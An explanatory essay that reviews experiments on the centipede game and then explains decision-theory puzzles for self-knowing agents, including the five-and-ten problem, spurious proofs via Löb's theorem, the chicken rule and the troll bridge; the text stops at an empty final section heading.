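Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey ran the first well-known experiment, *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (1992), with 136 students in California. Two players faced a pile of 40 cents and a pile of 10 cents. The first player could take the larger pile and leave the smaller one for the other, or pass, which doubled both piles and gave the second player the same choice. The game lasted at most four or six moves. Each student played about ten times, against a new opponent each time.

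The first player took the money at once in only 37 of 662 games, and in 23 games nobody took it. Most four-move games ended at the second or third move. Quadrupling the stakes in the four-move game raised the share of first players who took the money at once from 7 to 15 per cent.

McKelvey and Palfrey thought that a few players, about 5 per cent, were altruists who always passed, and that others imitated them. The first game above shows how this could work. Suppose 5 per cent of the people who play Ann's part always continue. If no selfish player imitated them, Bob would assume that anyone who continued was generous and would continue himself, so selfish players would gain by imitating them. If every selfish player did so, *q* would be only 0.05 and Bob would stop, so they would not gain. In equilibrium, about 10.5 per cent of the selfish players continue. *q* is then exactly one third,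 so Bob is indifferent, and if he continues a third of the time, selfish players are indifferent too. Fifteen per cent of those playing Ann's part then continue at move 1, three times as many as are generous.

In *Field Centipedes* (2009), Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij tested whether people used to reasoning backwards would behave differently. They recruited highly ranked players at chess tournaments for a six-move game. Of those who moved first, 69 per cent stopped at once, including every grandmaster. The researchers then paired chess players with students in a laboratory.

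In *Checkmate* (2011), Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff also recruited strong chess players for a centipede game, but got almost the opposite result. Fewer than 4 per cent of the games ended at the first move, and none of the grandmasters stopped there.

| Experiment | First player and opponent | Stopped at move 1 |
|---|---|---|
| McKelvey and Palfrey | Students, four moves | 7% |
| | Students, four moves, high stakes | 15% |
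| | Students, six moves | 1% |
| Palacios-Huerta and Volij, tournaments | Two chess players | 69% |
| Palacios-Huerta and Volij, laboratory | Two students | 3% |
| | Student, then chess player | 30% |
| | Chess player, then student | 37.5% |
| | Two chess players | 72.5% |
| Levitt, List and Sadoff | Two chess players | 3.9% |

The most informative comparison is within the laboratory experiment, where students stopped at once ten times as often against chess players as against other students, and chess players stopped at once about half as often against students as against each other. A player's own ability to reason backwards can't explain this, because the same kind of player chose differently depending on the opponent. Players seem to have considered what their opponent would do, as the critics of backward induction said they should.

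Nobody has fully explained why the two groups of chess players differed so much. Levitt, List and Sadoff argue that the centipede game is a poor test of backward induction, because a player who understands the argument perfectly may still expect the opponent to continue. They also had their chess players play Race to 100, in which two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins. A player who brings the total to 90 can win on the next turn, and a player who brings it to any lower multiple of 10 can also force a win. This strategy works whatever the player believes about the opponent. Many of the chess players found it, but their performance was not systematically related to their choices in the centipede game.

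Later work suggests that altruism is not the main reason people continue. *Non-equilibrium play in centipede games* (Bernardo García-Pola, Nagore Iriberri and Jaromír Kovářík, 2020) reports an experiment in which people played many centipede games, with payoffs chosen so that rival explanations would predict different choices. No single explanation fitted everyone, but two covered most of the choices that departed from backward induction. One is that people make mistakes, more often when a mistake costs little, and take other people's mistakes into account. The other, called level-*k* thinking, is that people reason only a few steps ahead and assume that their opponent reasons one step less.

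Level-*k* thinking gives a definite prediction for the first game. Level-0 players choose at random. At level 1, each player expects the other to do so, and both continue, because Bob can expect 4.50 and Ann 2.50. At level 2, Bob realises that a level-1 Ann would stop at move 3, so he stops at move 2, but Ann still expects Bob to continue, so she continues at move 1. She stops there only if she reasons at level 3. On this account, someone who continues may be perfectly rational and merely underestimate the opponent.

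Few of these experiments show directly how people interpret a surprise. *Do players reason by forward induction in dynamic perfect information games?* (2016) describes an experiment that tried to. People played against a computer that often departed from backward induction at the start of the game, and they knew that it always chose the best response to some belief about what they would do. Overall, they tended to respond as if the computer had given up a guaranteed payoff to try for a larger one, which is how someone with a strong belief in rationality would interpret the move. But most participants' choices could also be explained in other ways, such as by how willing they thought the computer was to take risks, so the experiment does not settle how they revised their beliefs.

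## The five-and-ten problem: a proof that makes its own conclusion true

Bob had to guess how Ann makes her decisions. A computer program that chooses actions may not need to guess how it makes its own decisions, because it can read its own code and prove what it will do. But this makes it hard for the program to suppose that it does anything else. Researchers illustrate the difficulty with a very easy decision. An agent that cares only about money may take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, but not both.

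Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give a reasonable-looking program that takes the five. In plain words, the world and the agent are:

```
World:
  if the agent takes 10, pay 10
  if the agent takes 5, pay 5

Agent:
  for a long but limited time, search for proofs of sentences of the form
    "if the agent takes 5, it gets x, and if it takes 10, it gets y"
    (x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10)
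  if the search finds a proof with x greater than y, take 5
  otherwise, take 10
```

The agent has the code of both programs, including its own. A standard trick called quining lets a program contain a complete description of itself. The "if" in the agent's sentences is the material conditional. The agent takes the ten unless it can prove that the five is better. If it searches for long enough, it finds such a proof and takes the five, even though the five isn't better.

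### Provability and Löb's theorem

The agent searches for proofs in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Programs and proofs are strings of symbols, and we can code any string as a number. Sentences about numbers can therefore describe what a program does, or state that a given sentence has a proof. For every sentence X there is a sentence "X is provable", which is true exactly when some number codes a proof of X from the axioms. We assume that Peano arithmetic is sound, meaning that everything provable in it is true.

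Given that assumption, one might expect Peano arithmetic to prove "if X is provable, then X" for every X. Löb's theorem, from 1955, shows that it does so only for sentences it can prove anyway:

If Peano arithmetic proves "if X is provable, then X", then it proves X.

The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then X".

1. Suppose L is provable. Peano arithmetic can check any proof in it, so it also proves "L is provable". Together with L, this gives X. So if L is provable, X is provable too.
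2. We are assuming a proof of "if X is provable, then X". Combined with step 1, this gives "if L is provable, then X".
3. That is just what L states, so we have proved L.
4. Since we have a proof of L, we can also prove "L is provable", and step 2 then gives X.

Löb's theorem requires a proof of "if X is provable, then X". *The Cartoon Guide to Löb’s Theorem* sets a puzzle in which someone overlooks this requirement and concludes that 2 = 1. The sentence "if '2 = 1' is provable, then 2 = 1" is true, because nobody can prove that 2 = 1, but the theorem doesn't apply to it because Peano arithmetic does not prove it.

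The theorem is little help in proving an ordinary sentence about numbers. The agent's sentences are unusual because a proof of one can change what the agent does, and therefore whether the sentence is true.

### The spurious proof

Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes 5, it gets 5, and if it takes 10, it gets 0". Anyone who has read the world's program will think the second half is wrong. But consider this argument:

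1. Suppose P is provable.
2. Then the agent's search finds a proof of it. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes 5.
3. The world pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take 10, so the second half of P is vacuously true.
5. Therefore P is true.

The argument relies only on the code of the two programs, so we can carry it out within Peano arithmetic, which therefore proves "if P is provable, then P". By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic also proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the five-dollar bill.

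Step 1 supposes only that P has a proof, not that P is true, so the argument is not circular. Every step is valid, and P is true of this agent. Thinking longer would not help the agent, because it has made no logical mistake to discover.

Peano arithmetic also proves the sentence we would have expected, "if the agent takes 5, it gets 5, and if it takes 10, it gets 10", directly from the world's program. The two sentences are consistent with each other. Together they imply that if the agent takes the ten, it gets both 0 and 10. That is impossible, so it follows that the agent doesn't take the ten, and in fact it doesn't.

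Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. *Spurious Counterfactuals* defines the more general term "spurious counterfactuals" as low evaluations of an action that can be proved only because they are self-fulfilling.

The error is in how the agent uses P. A proof that it will not take the ten does not establish what taking the ten is worth. From the same premise the agent could have proved that the ten would yield a million dollars, just as the traveller could prove that if she took the 8:15, the Moon would fall into the sea. The agent acts on the figure of 0 only because its program searches for sentences that support taking the five.

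People can make equally absurd predictions about things they know they will not do. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who knows she will take the ten and thinks she would have to be blind to take the five. This does her no harm, since the five is the worse choice. The agent's absurd prediction is about the better choice, so the agent never takes the ten and never finds out that the prediction is absurd.

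Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out that spurious proofs could cause this trouble, and Vladimir Slepnev then constructed an agent that is misled by one, in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. (UDT is updateless decision theory, a proposal for agents that may face copies or predictions of themselves.) Slepnev's agent receives a proof from another program, checks it, and does whatever the proof shows to be best. Action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. The other program searches for a proof that action 1 yields 5 and that any other action yields at most 5, and by Löb's theorem it finds one. A supplier of proofs can therefore lead this agent to a bad choice using only valid proofs.

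### What the agent has to know about its own search

Demski and Garrabrant admit to cheating slightly with their first program, which takes the ten by default and the five only if it finds a proof. A fairer program would take the bill supported by the first proof it found, so its choice would depend on the order in which it searched.

A popular retelling replaces the bills with roads. An autonomous car can take a fast road and arrive at 1pm, or a slow road and arrive at 2pm. The car lists every sentence of the form "if I take the fast road, I arrive at X, and if I take the slow road, I arrive at Y", where X and Y can each be 1, 2 or 3pm, and shuffles the list. For each sentence in turn, it searches all proofs of up to a million characters. As soon as it proves a sentence, it takes the road with the earlier arrival time in that sentence.

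By chance, the list begins with "if I take the fast road, I arrive at 3pm, and if I take the slow road, I arrive at 2pm". The car can work out from its code that if this sentence has a proof, it will take the slow road and arrive at 2pm. The sentence would then be true, since the car would not take the fast road. By Löb's theorem the sentence is provable, so the car takes the slow road and the passenger arrives an hour late. If the list had begun with "if I take the fast road, I arrive at 1pm, and if I take the slow road, I arrive at 3pm", the same reasoning would have led the car to take the fast road for an equally bad reason.

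Löb's theorem as stated above places no limit on the length of a proof, but another version covers proofs of bounded length, so the argument can still apply with a limit of a million characters. A limit protects the car only if it is too short to allow the spurious proof, and a limit that short may also exclude useful proofs.

Searching for short proofs first also helps only in simple cases. With the two bills, the ordinary proof that the ten yields 10 is very short, so the agent finds it first and takes the ten. Slepnev then adds a long calculation that the world has to finish before it pays the 10. The ordinary proof must include this calculation, while the spurious proof can ignore it and stays about the same length. A program that tries short proofs first could therefore find the spurious one first. If the long calculation ended in a payment of 0, the agent might make the right choice,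 but still because of a spurious proof.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, examines which kind of self-knowledge causes the problem. His agent considers each action separately and goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order until it reaches one it can prove. To derive a spurious proof, the agent must infer from "there is a proof that taking 10 yields 0" that "I will find that proof before a proof of any other payoff for 10", which it can do only if it knows its search order. If every agent could make this inference for every sentence, the same argument would also prove that the agent takes the ten, and arithmetic would be inconsistent.

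For a choice between two actions, his theorem leads to a simple rule, ignoring ties. The agent takes the worse action exactly when the first payoff it tests for the better action is lower than both of these:

- the real payoff of the worse action
- the first payoff it tests for the worse action

Suppose the agent first tests whether the five yields 5 and whether the ten yields 0. Since 0 is less than 5, it takes the five. If it first tests whether the ten yields 10, it takes the ten, no matter which value it tests first for the five.

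### Doing what one has proved one will not do

Vladimir Nesov proposed a repair called the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe". Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks for each action whether it can prove that it will not take that action. If it finds such a proof, it takes the action at once.

The agent never has to apply the rule if Peano arithmetic is sound. If the agent proved that it would not take the ten, it would take the ten, and Peano arithmetic would have a false theorem. So there is no such proof. There is no proof of P either, because P and the world's program together entail that the agent does not take the ten. The agent can then compare the bills using only the ordinary proofs.

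Benson-Tilsen considers the rule effective but not fully satisfactory. The agent deliberately prevents itself from knowing what it will do, and it isn't clear that an agent able to edit its own code would keep such a rule. The rule is also hard to translate into probabilities. The obvious translation is to take any action that has a probability of zero, but in one theory of probabilities for mathematical statements, this may only raise that probability to an infinitesimal. The rule's guarantee also depends on the soundness of arithmetic, which the agent cannot prove, so the rule fails in the troll bridge problem.

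Some agents don't need the rule. Fallenstein (2013) points out in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* that an agent is safe if it accepts any action it can prove is good enough. For example, an agent that wants at least $7 takes an action only after proving "if I take this action, I get at least $7". Since it then takes the action, the "if" part is true and the statement can't be vacuous. Only an agent that compares actions has to evaluate the ones it rejects.

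Real agents, unlike idealised ones, can seldom prove that an action is the best possible. But Fallenstein argues that the problem also affects a more modest agent, which departs from its fallback option only if it can prove that something else is better. The program at the start of this section works this way, with the ten as its fallback, and it takes the five.

### Testing the best payoff first

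An agent can compare actions safely if it searches in the right order. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a procedure that lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome in turn, it checks every action for a proof in Peano arithmetic that the action leads to that outcome, and it takes the first action that has one. The paper assumes that the agent has an oracle, an imaginary device that always determines correctly whether such a proof exists, because no real program could.

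With the two bills, the agent starts with the $10 outcome. It may first check for a proof that taking the five yields $10. If there were one, the agent would take the five and get $5, and Peano arithmetic would have proved a falsehood, so no such proof exists. The agent then checks for a proof that taking the ten yields $10. This follows from the world's program, so the agent takes the ten. It never checks whether an action yields $0.

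This order keeps spurious proofs from misleading the agent. The agent never uses a spurious proof that makes an action look worse than it is, because it finds a proof of a higher payoff first. Soundness rules out spurious proofs that make an action look better than it is, because the agent would take the action and the proof's conclusion would be false.

Benson-Tilsen proved that this is the only safe approach for his agents. Someone who knows the possible payoffs, but not which action leads to which, can guarantee the best choice only by having the agent test the highest payoff first for every action. He regards this as a form of playing chicken. If the agent could prove that it would not take some action, it could also prove that the action yielded the highest payoff, and it would choose an action based on such a proof.

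The protection disappears when the procedure evaluates some other program's options. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a program that always outputs "Low", where the payoff is 3 for "High", 2 for "Medium" and 1 for "Low". Peano arithmetic proves that the program never outputs "Medium", so it also proves that if the program outputs "Medium", the payoff is 3. Depending on the order of the options, the procedure may then recommend "Medium". Nothing falsifies the recommendation, because the program still outputs "Low". Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent with options.

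The procedure also needs proofs of what actions lead to. It may find none if the world involves chance or contains other agents that are searching for proofs about this agent.

### Judging a conditional by the length of its proof

Spurious proofs would be harmless if the agent could recognise them. Scott Garrabrant informally conjectured that proof length might help. His conjecture was roughly that B would really happen if A were true, provided that "if A, then B" has a short proof and "if A, then not B" has either a much longer proof or none. Slepnev's long calculation suggests that length is an unreliable guide, since it makes the spurious proof the shorter one.

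*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a case in which the conditional that seems wrong is provable and its rival has no proof at all:

```
World:
  if the agent takes action 1:
    pay 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent, and 0 if it is not
  if the agent takes action 2, pay 5

Agent:
  if "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 10" is provable, take action 1
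  otherwise, take action 2
```

Nearly all mathematicians believe that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so it seems that the agent would get 10 by taking action 1. But Peano arithmetic proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0:

1. Suppose the agent takes action 1 and does not get 0. According to the world's program, it gets 10 and Peano arithmetic is consistent.
2. According to the agent's program, it takes action 1 only if its search succeeds. So "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 10" is provable.
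3. Peano arithmetic can verify a successful search, so "the agent takes action 1" is provable as well. It follows that "the agent gets 10" is provable, and therefore that "Peano arithmetic is consistent" is provable.
4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. This contradicts step 1.

There is no proof that the agent would get 10. If there were, the agent would take action 1, and Peano arithmetic would prove both that it gets 10 and that it gets 0. So Garrabrant's conjecture implies that the agent would get 0 if it took action 1. The conjecture also implies that Peano arithmetic would be inconsistent if the agent took action 1, and it is strange for an action to affect whether arithmetic is consistent.

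*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture* locates the fault in step 2, which infers from the agent's action that its search must have succeeded. The search causes the action, so this inference runs backwards, from effect to cause. Pearl prevents such backtracking by deleting an equation, but a proof has no equation to delete because each line of the agent's code is just another premise.

The conjecture also fails when both proofs exist. Suppose the agent searches only for proofs of length up to *n*. The proof that it would get 0 is still short, since its length grows only with the logarithm of *n*. There is now also a proof that it would get 10, because simulating the agent's program in Peano arithmetic proves that it takes action 2, which makes the sentence vacuously true. But that proof must be longer than *n*, or the agent would have found it and taken action 1.

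The example also shows a limit of testing the best payoff first. The agent reasons in much that way, and it settles for 5.

### Adding uncertainty and random choices

A real-world agent is never certain what it will do, since its hardware might fail. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that this uncertainty helps much. If the agent is 95 per cent sure that it faces the five-and-ten problem as described, the spurious proof still works on the assumption that it does.

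Giving an agent a small probability of acting differently makes its conditional probabilities defined, but not necessarily sensible. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left-hand path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. If it goes right, it is probably malfunctioning, and many other things are likely to go wrong. An agent that goes left for that reason has learned nothing about the right-hand path.

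In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant considers agents that learn from experience. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by simulating a market in which traders who bet well gain more influence over the prices. Here the agent uses the market to estimate how much it will get if it takes the five and how much if it takes the ten, then takes the bill with the higher estimate.

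*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows that the agent may take the five every time. One trader starts with most of the wealth and bets that the five would pay 5 and that the ten would pay less. Both bets are conditional, so each is void if the agent doesn't take that bill. When the agent takes the five, the bet on the five is accurate and the bet on the ten is void, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bets in the next round. A reader suggested giving the other traders enough money to keep the probability of each action above some minimum. But a minimum probability can't bankrupt the dishonest trader, who loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the ten.

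The usual remedy is to make the agent explore by taking each action at random with a small probability ε. It then sometimes takes the ten, the trader loses its bets, and the agent learns to take the ten nearly always. According to Demski and Garrabrant, this works only if the agent cannot predict when it will explore. Otherwise, it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. They suggest that an agent should take a different action if it is too sure which action it will take, a rule close to the chicken rule.

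Exploration is risky because some actions are disastrous even if taken only once. It can also lead the agent to learn the wrong policy. Garrabrant imagines that the agent also gets a large reward, say $100, if the market predicts that it will take the five. An agent that reliably takes the five gets about $105, and one that reliably takes the ten gets about $10. But the market can't predict a random choice, so whenever the agent explores, the prediction is the same whichever bill it takes. The ten therefore always looks $5 better, and the agent learns to take it and loses the $100.

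Demski and Garrabrant give a more familiar example. Someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. If she stole once at random, she might go unpunished, since the interviewer could not have predicted the theft and may regard it as an anomaly. A guard who explored in this way might conclude that stealing is worthwhile. But if she stole as a rule, the interviewer would see this and not hire her. An unpredictable action can therefore have different consequences from the same action taken as a policy.

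The discussion of Garrabrant's post mentions a simpler fix for the original five-and-ten problem, which is to require the market to assign probability 1 to everything already proved. That would work here because the payoffs follow from the world's program. But researchers want to use logical inductors for decisions in which the agent can't prove what its actions lead to, and the requirement would not be enough for those.

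### Almost never taking the ten

Suppose an agent is certain that it will take the five. Its expected payoff conditional on taking the ten is then undefined, so it can adopt any estimate, including one low enough to justify taking the five. This situation is unstable, because if the agent assigned even a one-in-a-billion chance to taking the ten, that expected payoff would be $10 and the agent would take the ten instead.

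*EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* uses this instability to improve evidential decision theory (EDT). A conditional oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions such as "am I more likely to win if I take the ten than if I take the five?" It must answer even if the agent never takes the ten. To rule out arbitrary answers, the definition requires the oracle to be the limit of a sequence of slightly inaccurate oracles, under which every action has positive probability. Under each of these oracles, the agent would do better by taking the ten, so this must also hold in the limit. The agent therefore takes the ten with certainty, without needing random exploration. Selten's trembling hands in the centipede game use the same idea.

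The method can fail when there are three options. *EDT solves 5 and 10* handles these by splitting the agent into two smaller agents with the same goal. The first either accepts a payoff of 0 or passes control to the second, which chooses between payoffs of ½ and 1. The first should pass and the second should choose 1, but there is also a stable solution in which the second always chooses ½, because it expects that if it chose 1, the first would have accepted 0. The first agent never accepts 0 in the limit, but in some of the sequences that approach the limit, it is more likely to accept 0 when the second chooses 1. The oracle's answers preserve that connection, so an irrational threat with a probability of zero can still influence the second agent's choice.

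### Is it only the wrong "if"?

All these agents work out what follows from the statement that they take the ten. They could instead work out what happens to a program that really does take it, an option Benson-Tilsen mentions. When the payoff depends only on which action a program takes, the agent can search for proofs about other programs and the payoffs they would receive.

In a more elaborate version, the agent reasons about modified copies of itself. Each copy has the same code as the agent, except that it returns a fixed action in the present situation. One copy takes the five and the other takes the ten, and the agent proves what the world would pay each of them. The statement "the copy that takes the ten gets 0" is false, because that copy does take the ten and the world pays it 10. Since the statement cannot be vacuously true, the argument from Löb's theorem fails, and the agent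 finds the right answer whatever order it searches in.

Replacing the agent's choice with a fixed one is an intervention like Pearl's, and it has the same limits. Suppose the agent plays a game against a machine that runs the same program. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent that replaces its own choice and leaves the other machine's choice unchanged will find that defecting is better by 1 whatever the other does. Both machines reason this way, so both defect and get 1 each. If the agent instead searched for proofs about its actual program, it could discover that both machines must make the same choice, so cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1. Benson-Tilsen keeps the original sentences because he wants to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by logical deduction. An agent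 that uses the copying method could also cooperate, but someone would have to tell it which parts of the world to replace along with itself.

A commenter on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* doubted that the five-and-ten problem is deep. The commenter called it the result of a hack, in which researchers used the "if" of logic (the material conditional) in place of the "if" of counterfactuals to reuse existing proof methods. Almost any other approach would avoid the problem, the commenter argued, so a new theory deserves little credit for doing so. The post's author replied that evidential decision theory has the same trouble without using the material conditional, since an agent certain of taking the five cannot assign a defined value to taking the ten. The commenter accepted that the problem was broader than they had realised, but still thought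 it difficult only for systems with a particular weakness.

The commenter is right about the program at the start of this section, which an intervention fixes completely. But the wealthy trader didn't rely on vacuous truth, and the agent still took the five. Both the trader's bets and the spurious proof keep the agent from taking the ten, and nothing the agent observes while taking the five can correct its estimate.

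The post's author also objected to interventions because they have the agent consider physically impossible situations. Suppose a demon watches for violations of the laws of physics and destroys the universe if it finds one. The demon shouldn't affect anyone's decisions, since there are no violations to find. But an agent that supposes it breaks the laws of physics whenever it imagines acting differently would expect every alternative to destroy the universe. An agent that knows its own code also has to consider logically impossible situations, because a program's output is a mathematical fact and the agent must suppose that its own program outputs something else. Demski and Garrabrant note that most existing accounts of counterfactuals do not cover such suppositions.

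## The troll bridge: an action rejected as a sign of faulty reasoning

The chicken rule and testing the best payoff first both stop an agent from rejecting the ten-dollar bill because of a spurious proof. Sam Eisenstat showed that an agent with these protections can still reject a good action. Abram Demski presents the result as a story in *Troll Bridge*. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. The agent can instead wade through the stream, which is worse than crossing safely but better than an explosion.

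In the simplest version, the troll checks whether the agent's logic, Peano arithmetic, is consistent:

```
World:
  if the agent crosses:
    pay 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent, and -10 if it is not
  if the agent stays off the bridge, pay 0

Agent:
  if "if the agent crosses, it gets 10" is provable, cross
  otherwise, stay off the bridge
```

Demski's agent takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. We can simplify the agent to this program. The set-up is the same as in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, except for the payoffs. Peano arithmetic is almost certainly consistent, so the bridge is almost certainly safe, but the agent proves that crossing would lead to disaster.

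### The proof

Let D be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose that D is provable and that the agent crosses.
2. According to its program, the agent crosses only if "if the agent crosses, it gets 10" is provable.
3. Peano arithmetic therefore proves both that crossing yields −10 and that crossing yields 10. Together these imply that the agent does not cross, so Peano arithmetic proves that too.
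4. Peano arithmetic can also verify the successful search in step 2, so it proves that the agent crosses.
5. Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.
6. So if D is provable, then crossing yields −10, which is what D states.
7. Steps 1 to 6 use only the code of the two programs, so Peano arithmetic can prove "if D is provable, then D". By Löb's theorem, it proves D.

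Demski first supposes that the agent crosses, then applies Löb's theorem under that supposition. A reader pointed out that this is not valid in general. The order above avoids the problem because no supposition is still in force at step 7.

If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the agent finds no proof that crossing yields 10, so it stays off the bridge and gets 0.

The chicken rule can't help here because the program already has a version of it built in. A proof that the agent does not cross would also prove, vacuously, that crossing yields 10, and the agent would then cross. In the five-and-ten problem, the low estimate for taking the ten was true only because the agent did not take it. Here the proof includes a reason for the explosion: an agent with this program would cross only if its logic were broken.

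### Refusing to cross and being certain of disaster

Demski objects to the agent's reasoning, not to its refusal to cross. The agent acts only on proofs, and it can't prove that the bridge is safe, because Peano arithmetic, if consistent, can't prove its own consistency. But an agent that can't tell whether the bridge is safe should be uncertain what would happen if it crossed, and this one is certain that the bridge would blow up. It also reasons as though crossing the bridge could make arithmetic inconsistent.

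Demski calls the problem "the real smoking lesion" because the agent avoids an act that would be a symptom of an internal fault but not its cause. A proof-based agent adds "I cross" to what it knows and works out what follows, as it would if it had observed itself crossing.

One reader objected that the argument depends on what the agent does when it finds no useful proof. If the agent crossed by default, crossing would no longer show that it had proved anything. Demski replied that an agent's good sense should not depend on such a detail, and that we can change the troll so that it also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses by default. The agent would then no longer seem to control arithmetic, but it would still reject crossing as a sign of its own bad reasoning. Demski had not checked the proof for this version in detail.

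### An agent that weighs risks

An agent that uses probabilities should do better, since it can accept a small risk for a large reward. Demski gives it a probability of zero for anything its logic refutes, and the following rules:

- If it gives crossing a probability of zero, it crosses. If it gives staying off a probability of zero, it stays off. This is a chicken rule for probabilities.
- Otherwise, it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and it stays off if there is a tie.

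The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because it gave crossing a probability of zero. If the agent's logic is sound, this never happens, but the agent can't prove that its logic is sound.

The proof has the same structure as before. Suppose D is provable and the agent crosses. Since the agent accepts whatever is provable, it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying off, so it can't have crossed for the payoff. It must have crossed because of the chicken rule, in which case the troll blows up the bridge. So if D is provable, D is true, and by Löb's theorem D is provable. The agent is therefore certain that crossing yields −10, and it stays off.

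The size of the loss makes no difference, because the proof relies only on an explosion being worse than staying off the bridge. Suppose the loss from an explosion is 0.000001 instead of 10. An agent that weighed the risk would cross unless it was more than 99.99999 per cent sure of an explosion. Demski's agent still refuses to cross, whatever probability it gave to a fault in its logic before it found the proof. This failure is much worse than the first agent's, because this agent was supposed to be able to take a calculated risk.

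### An agent that learns

An agent that faces the bridge many times could occasionally cross at random to learn whether it holds. Demski argues that the troll should punish this too, because the agent's reason for crossing is not that crossing is a good idea. He sees random exploration as a close relative of the chicken rule. Under the chicken rule, the agent takes an action if its probability is zero. Under a looser rule, the agent would take it if its probability were below some small ε, and under random exploration, the agent takes it with probability ε.

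The troll therefore blows up the bridge if the agent is exploring or if its logic is inconsistent. Suppose D is provable for a given round and the agent crosses in that round. Then the agent must be exploring or have inconsistent logic, because otherwise it would see that staying off is better. In either case the troll blows up the bridge, so Löb's theorem again gives a proof of D.

Demski reports a stranger result for an exploring agent that uses a logical inductor, though he leaves out his proof. This agent may cross safely for a long time and reliably collect 10. It then stops when it finds the proof against crossing, because it trusts a proof more than its experience.

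Ordinary reinforcement learners, which learn from rewards without proving anything about themselves, have a milder problem. If the troll punishes exploration, an initially pessimistic learner may never discover that the bridge is safe, but an initially optimistic one crosses at once and keeps crossing. Demski does not count this as a real troll bridge because the outcome depends on the learner's initial beliefs, whereas the proof stops a logical agent from crossing whatever it believed at the start.

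### Is the agent right?

Some readers of *Troll Bridge* thought the agent's reasoning was sane. One argued roughly that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so it has proved its own consistency, which means it is inconsistent and the bridge blows up. Each step is sound for the proof-based agent. An engineer who knew its program and saw it walk onto the bridge should conclude that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent and expect an explosion.

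Another reader suggested that this is the right way for an observer to reason about the agent but the wrong way for the agent to decide what to do, and Demski agreed. The two sentences about Oswald differ in the same way. "If the agent crossed, its logic was faulty" describes what an observer could infer from the crossing, but an agent choosing whether to cross needs to know what crossing would cause.

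Demski defends this with an example from chess. Suppose a player can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate. She concludes that she would bungle the checkmate if she made the move, so she doesn't make it. Demski thinks a player should work out what a move leads to before asking whether making it would be insane. Otherwise she may avoid a move only because it looks insane, even though it looks that way only because she would avoid it.

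A reader answered that a player can sensibly treat their own moves as evidence of how well they are playing. A player whose skill varies from day to day, and whose last few moves were foolish, should be wary of a gambit that requires precise play. Demski conceded that a player may expect more bad moves after one that looks bad, and that the agent's reasoning on the bridge would make sense too if it were of this kind. He still rejects the circular case, in which the only evidence that a move is bad is that bad moves would follow it, and the only reason to expect those later moves is that the first one is bad.

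It is debatable whether the proof-based agent's argument is circular in this way. The agent has an independent reason to distrust crossing, since it can't prove that the bridge is safe and never knowingly takes a risk. Demski admitted that he could imagine coming to think that this agent is reasoning sensibly. The probabilistic agent lacks that reason, because it is allowed to take risks and may think the odds are excellent before it finds the proof. Its certainty comes entirely from an argument about what would follow if that certainty were already justified.

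### Agents that are uncertain about logic

The probabilistic proof assumes that the agent accepts everything provable, which no real agent could do. A reader therefore objected that an agent unsure about logic would cross. It would need only a rough estimate that crossing is 99 per cent likely to yield 10, not a proof, and crossing on that basis is no sign of inconsistency.

Demski answered that a proof is still a proof for an uncertain agent. Once the agent finds the proof of D, it becomes certain of D, and its earlier estimate no longer matters. The reader then found a more precise objection, which turns on what "provable" means in the argument:

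- If it means provable in Peano arithmetic, D might be provable without the agent having found the proof. The agent could then cross because its estimate was still favourable, so we can't infer that it crossed for a bad reason.
- If it means provable within the agent's own limited search, the inference works, but the ordinary version of Löb's theorem does not cover limited searches.

Demski pointed to Andrew Critch's version of the theorem for proofs of bounded length. He acknowledged that the argument then needs further assumptions, because a limited search might not find the right proof. The objection therefore shows that some agents with limited reasoning can cross. But they can cross only as long as they miss a fairly short proof, so an agent that became better at logic could lose that ability.

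Someone might design an agent to stop thinking before it reaches the proof. Demski objects that the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop early, when its estimates are likely to be poor. If it wrongly classed a useful line of thought as dangerous, it would have no way to find out.

Another reader proposed letting the agent erase a harmful conclusion after reaching it. Demski replied with a case in which a powerful being rewards one action and punishes all others, but only if the agent ever realises this. An agent that realises it and then erases the thought no longer knows which action to take, and the being punishes it anyway.

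### Beliefs about actions that need not follow proofs

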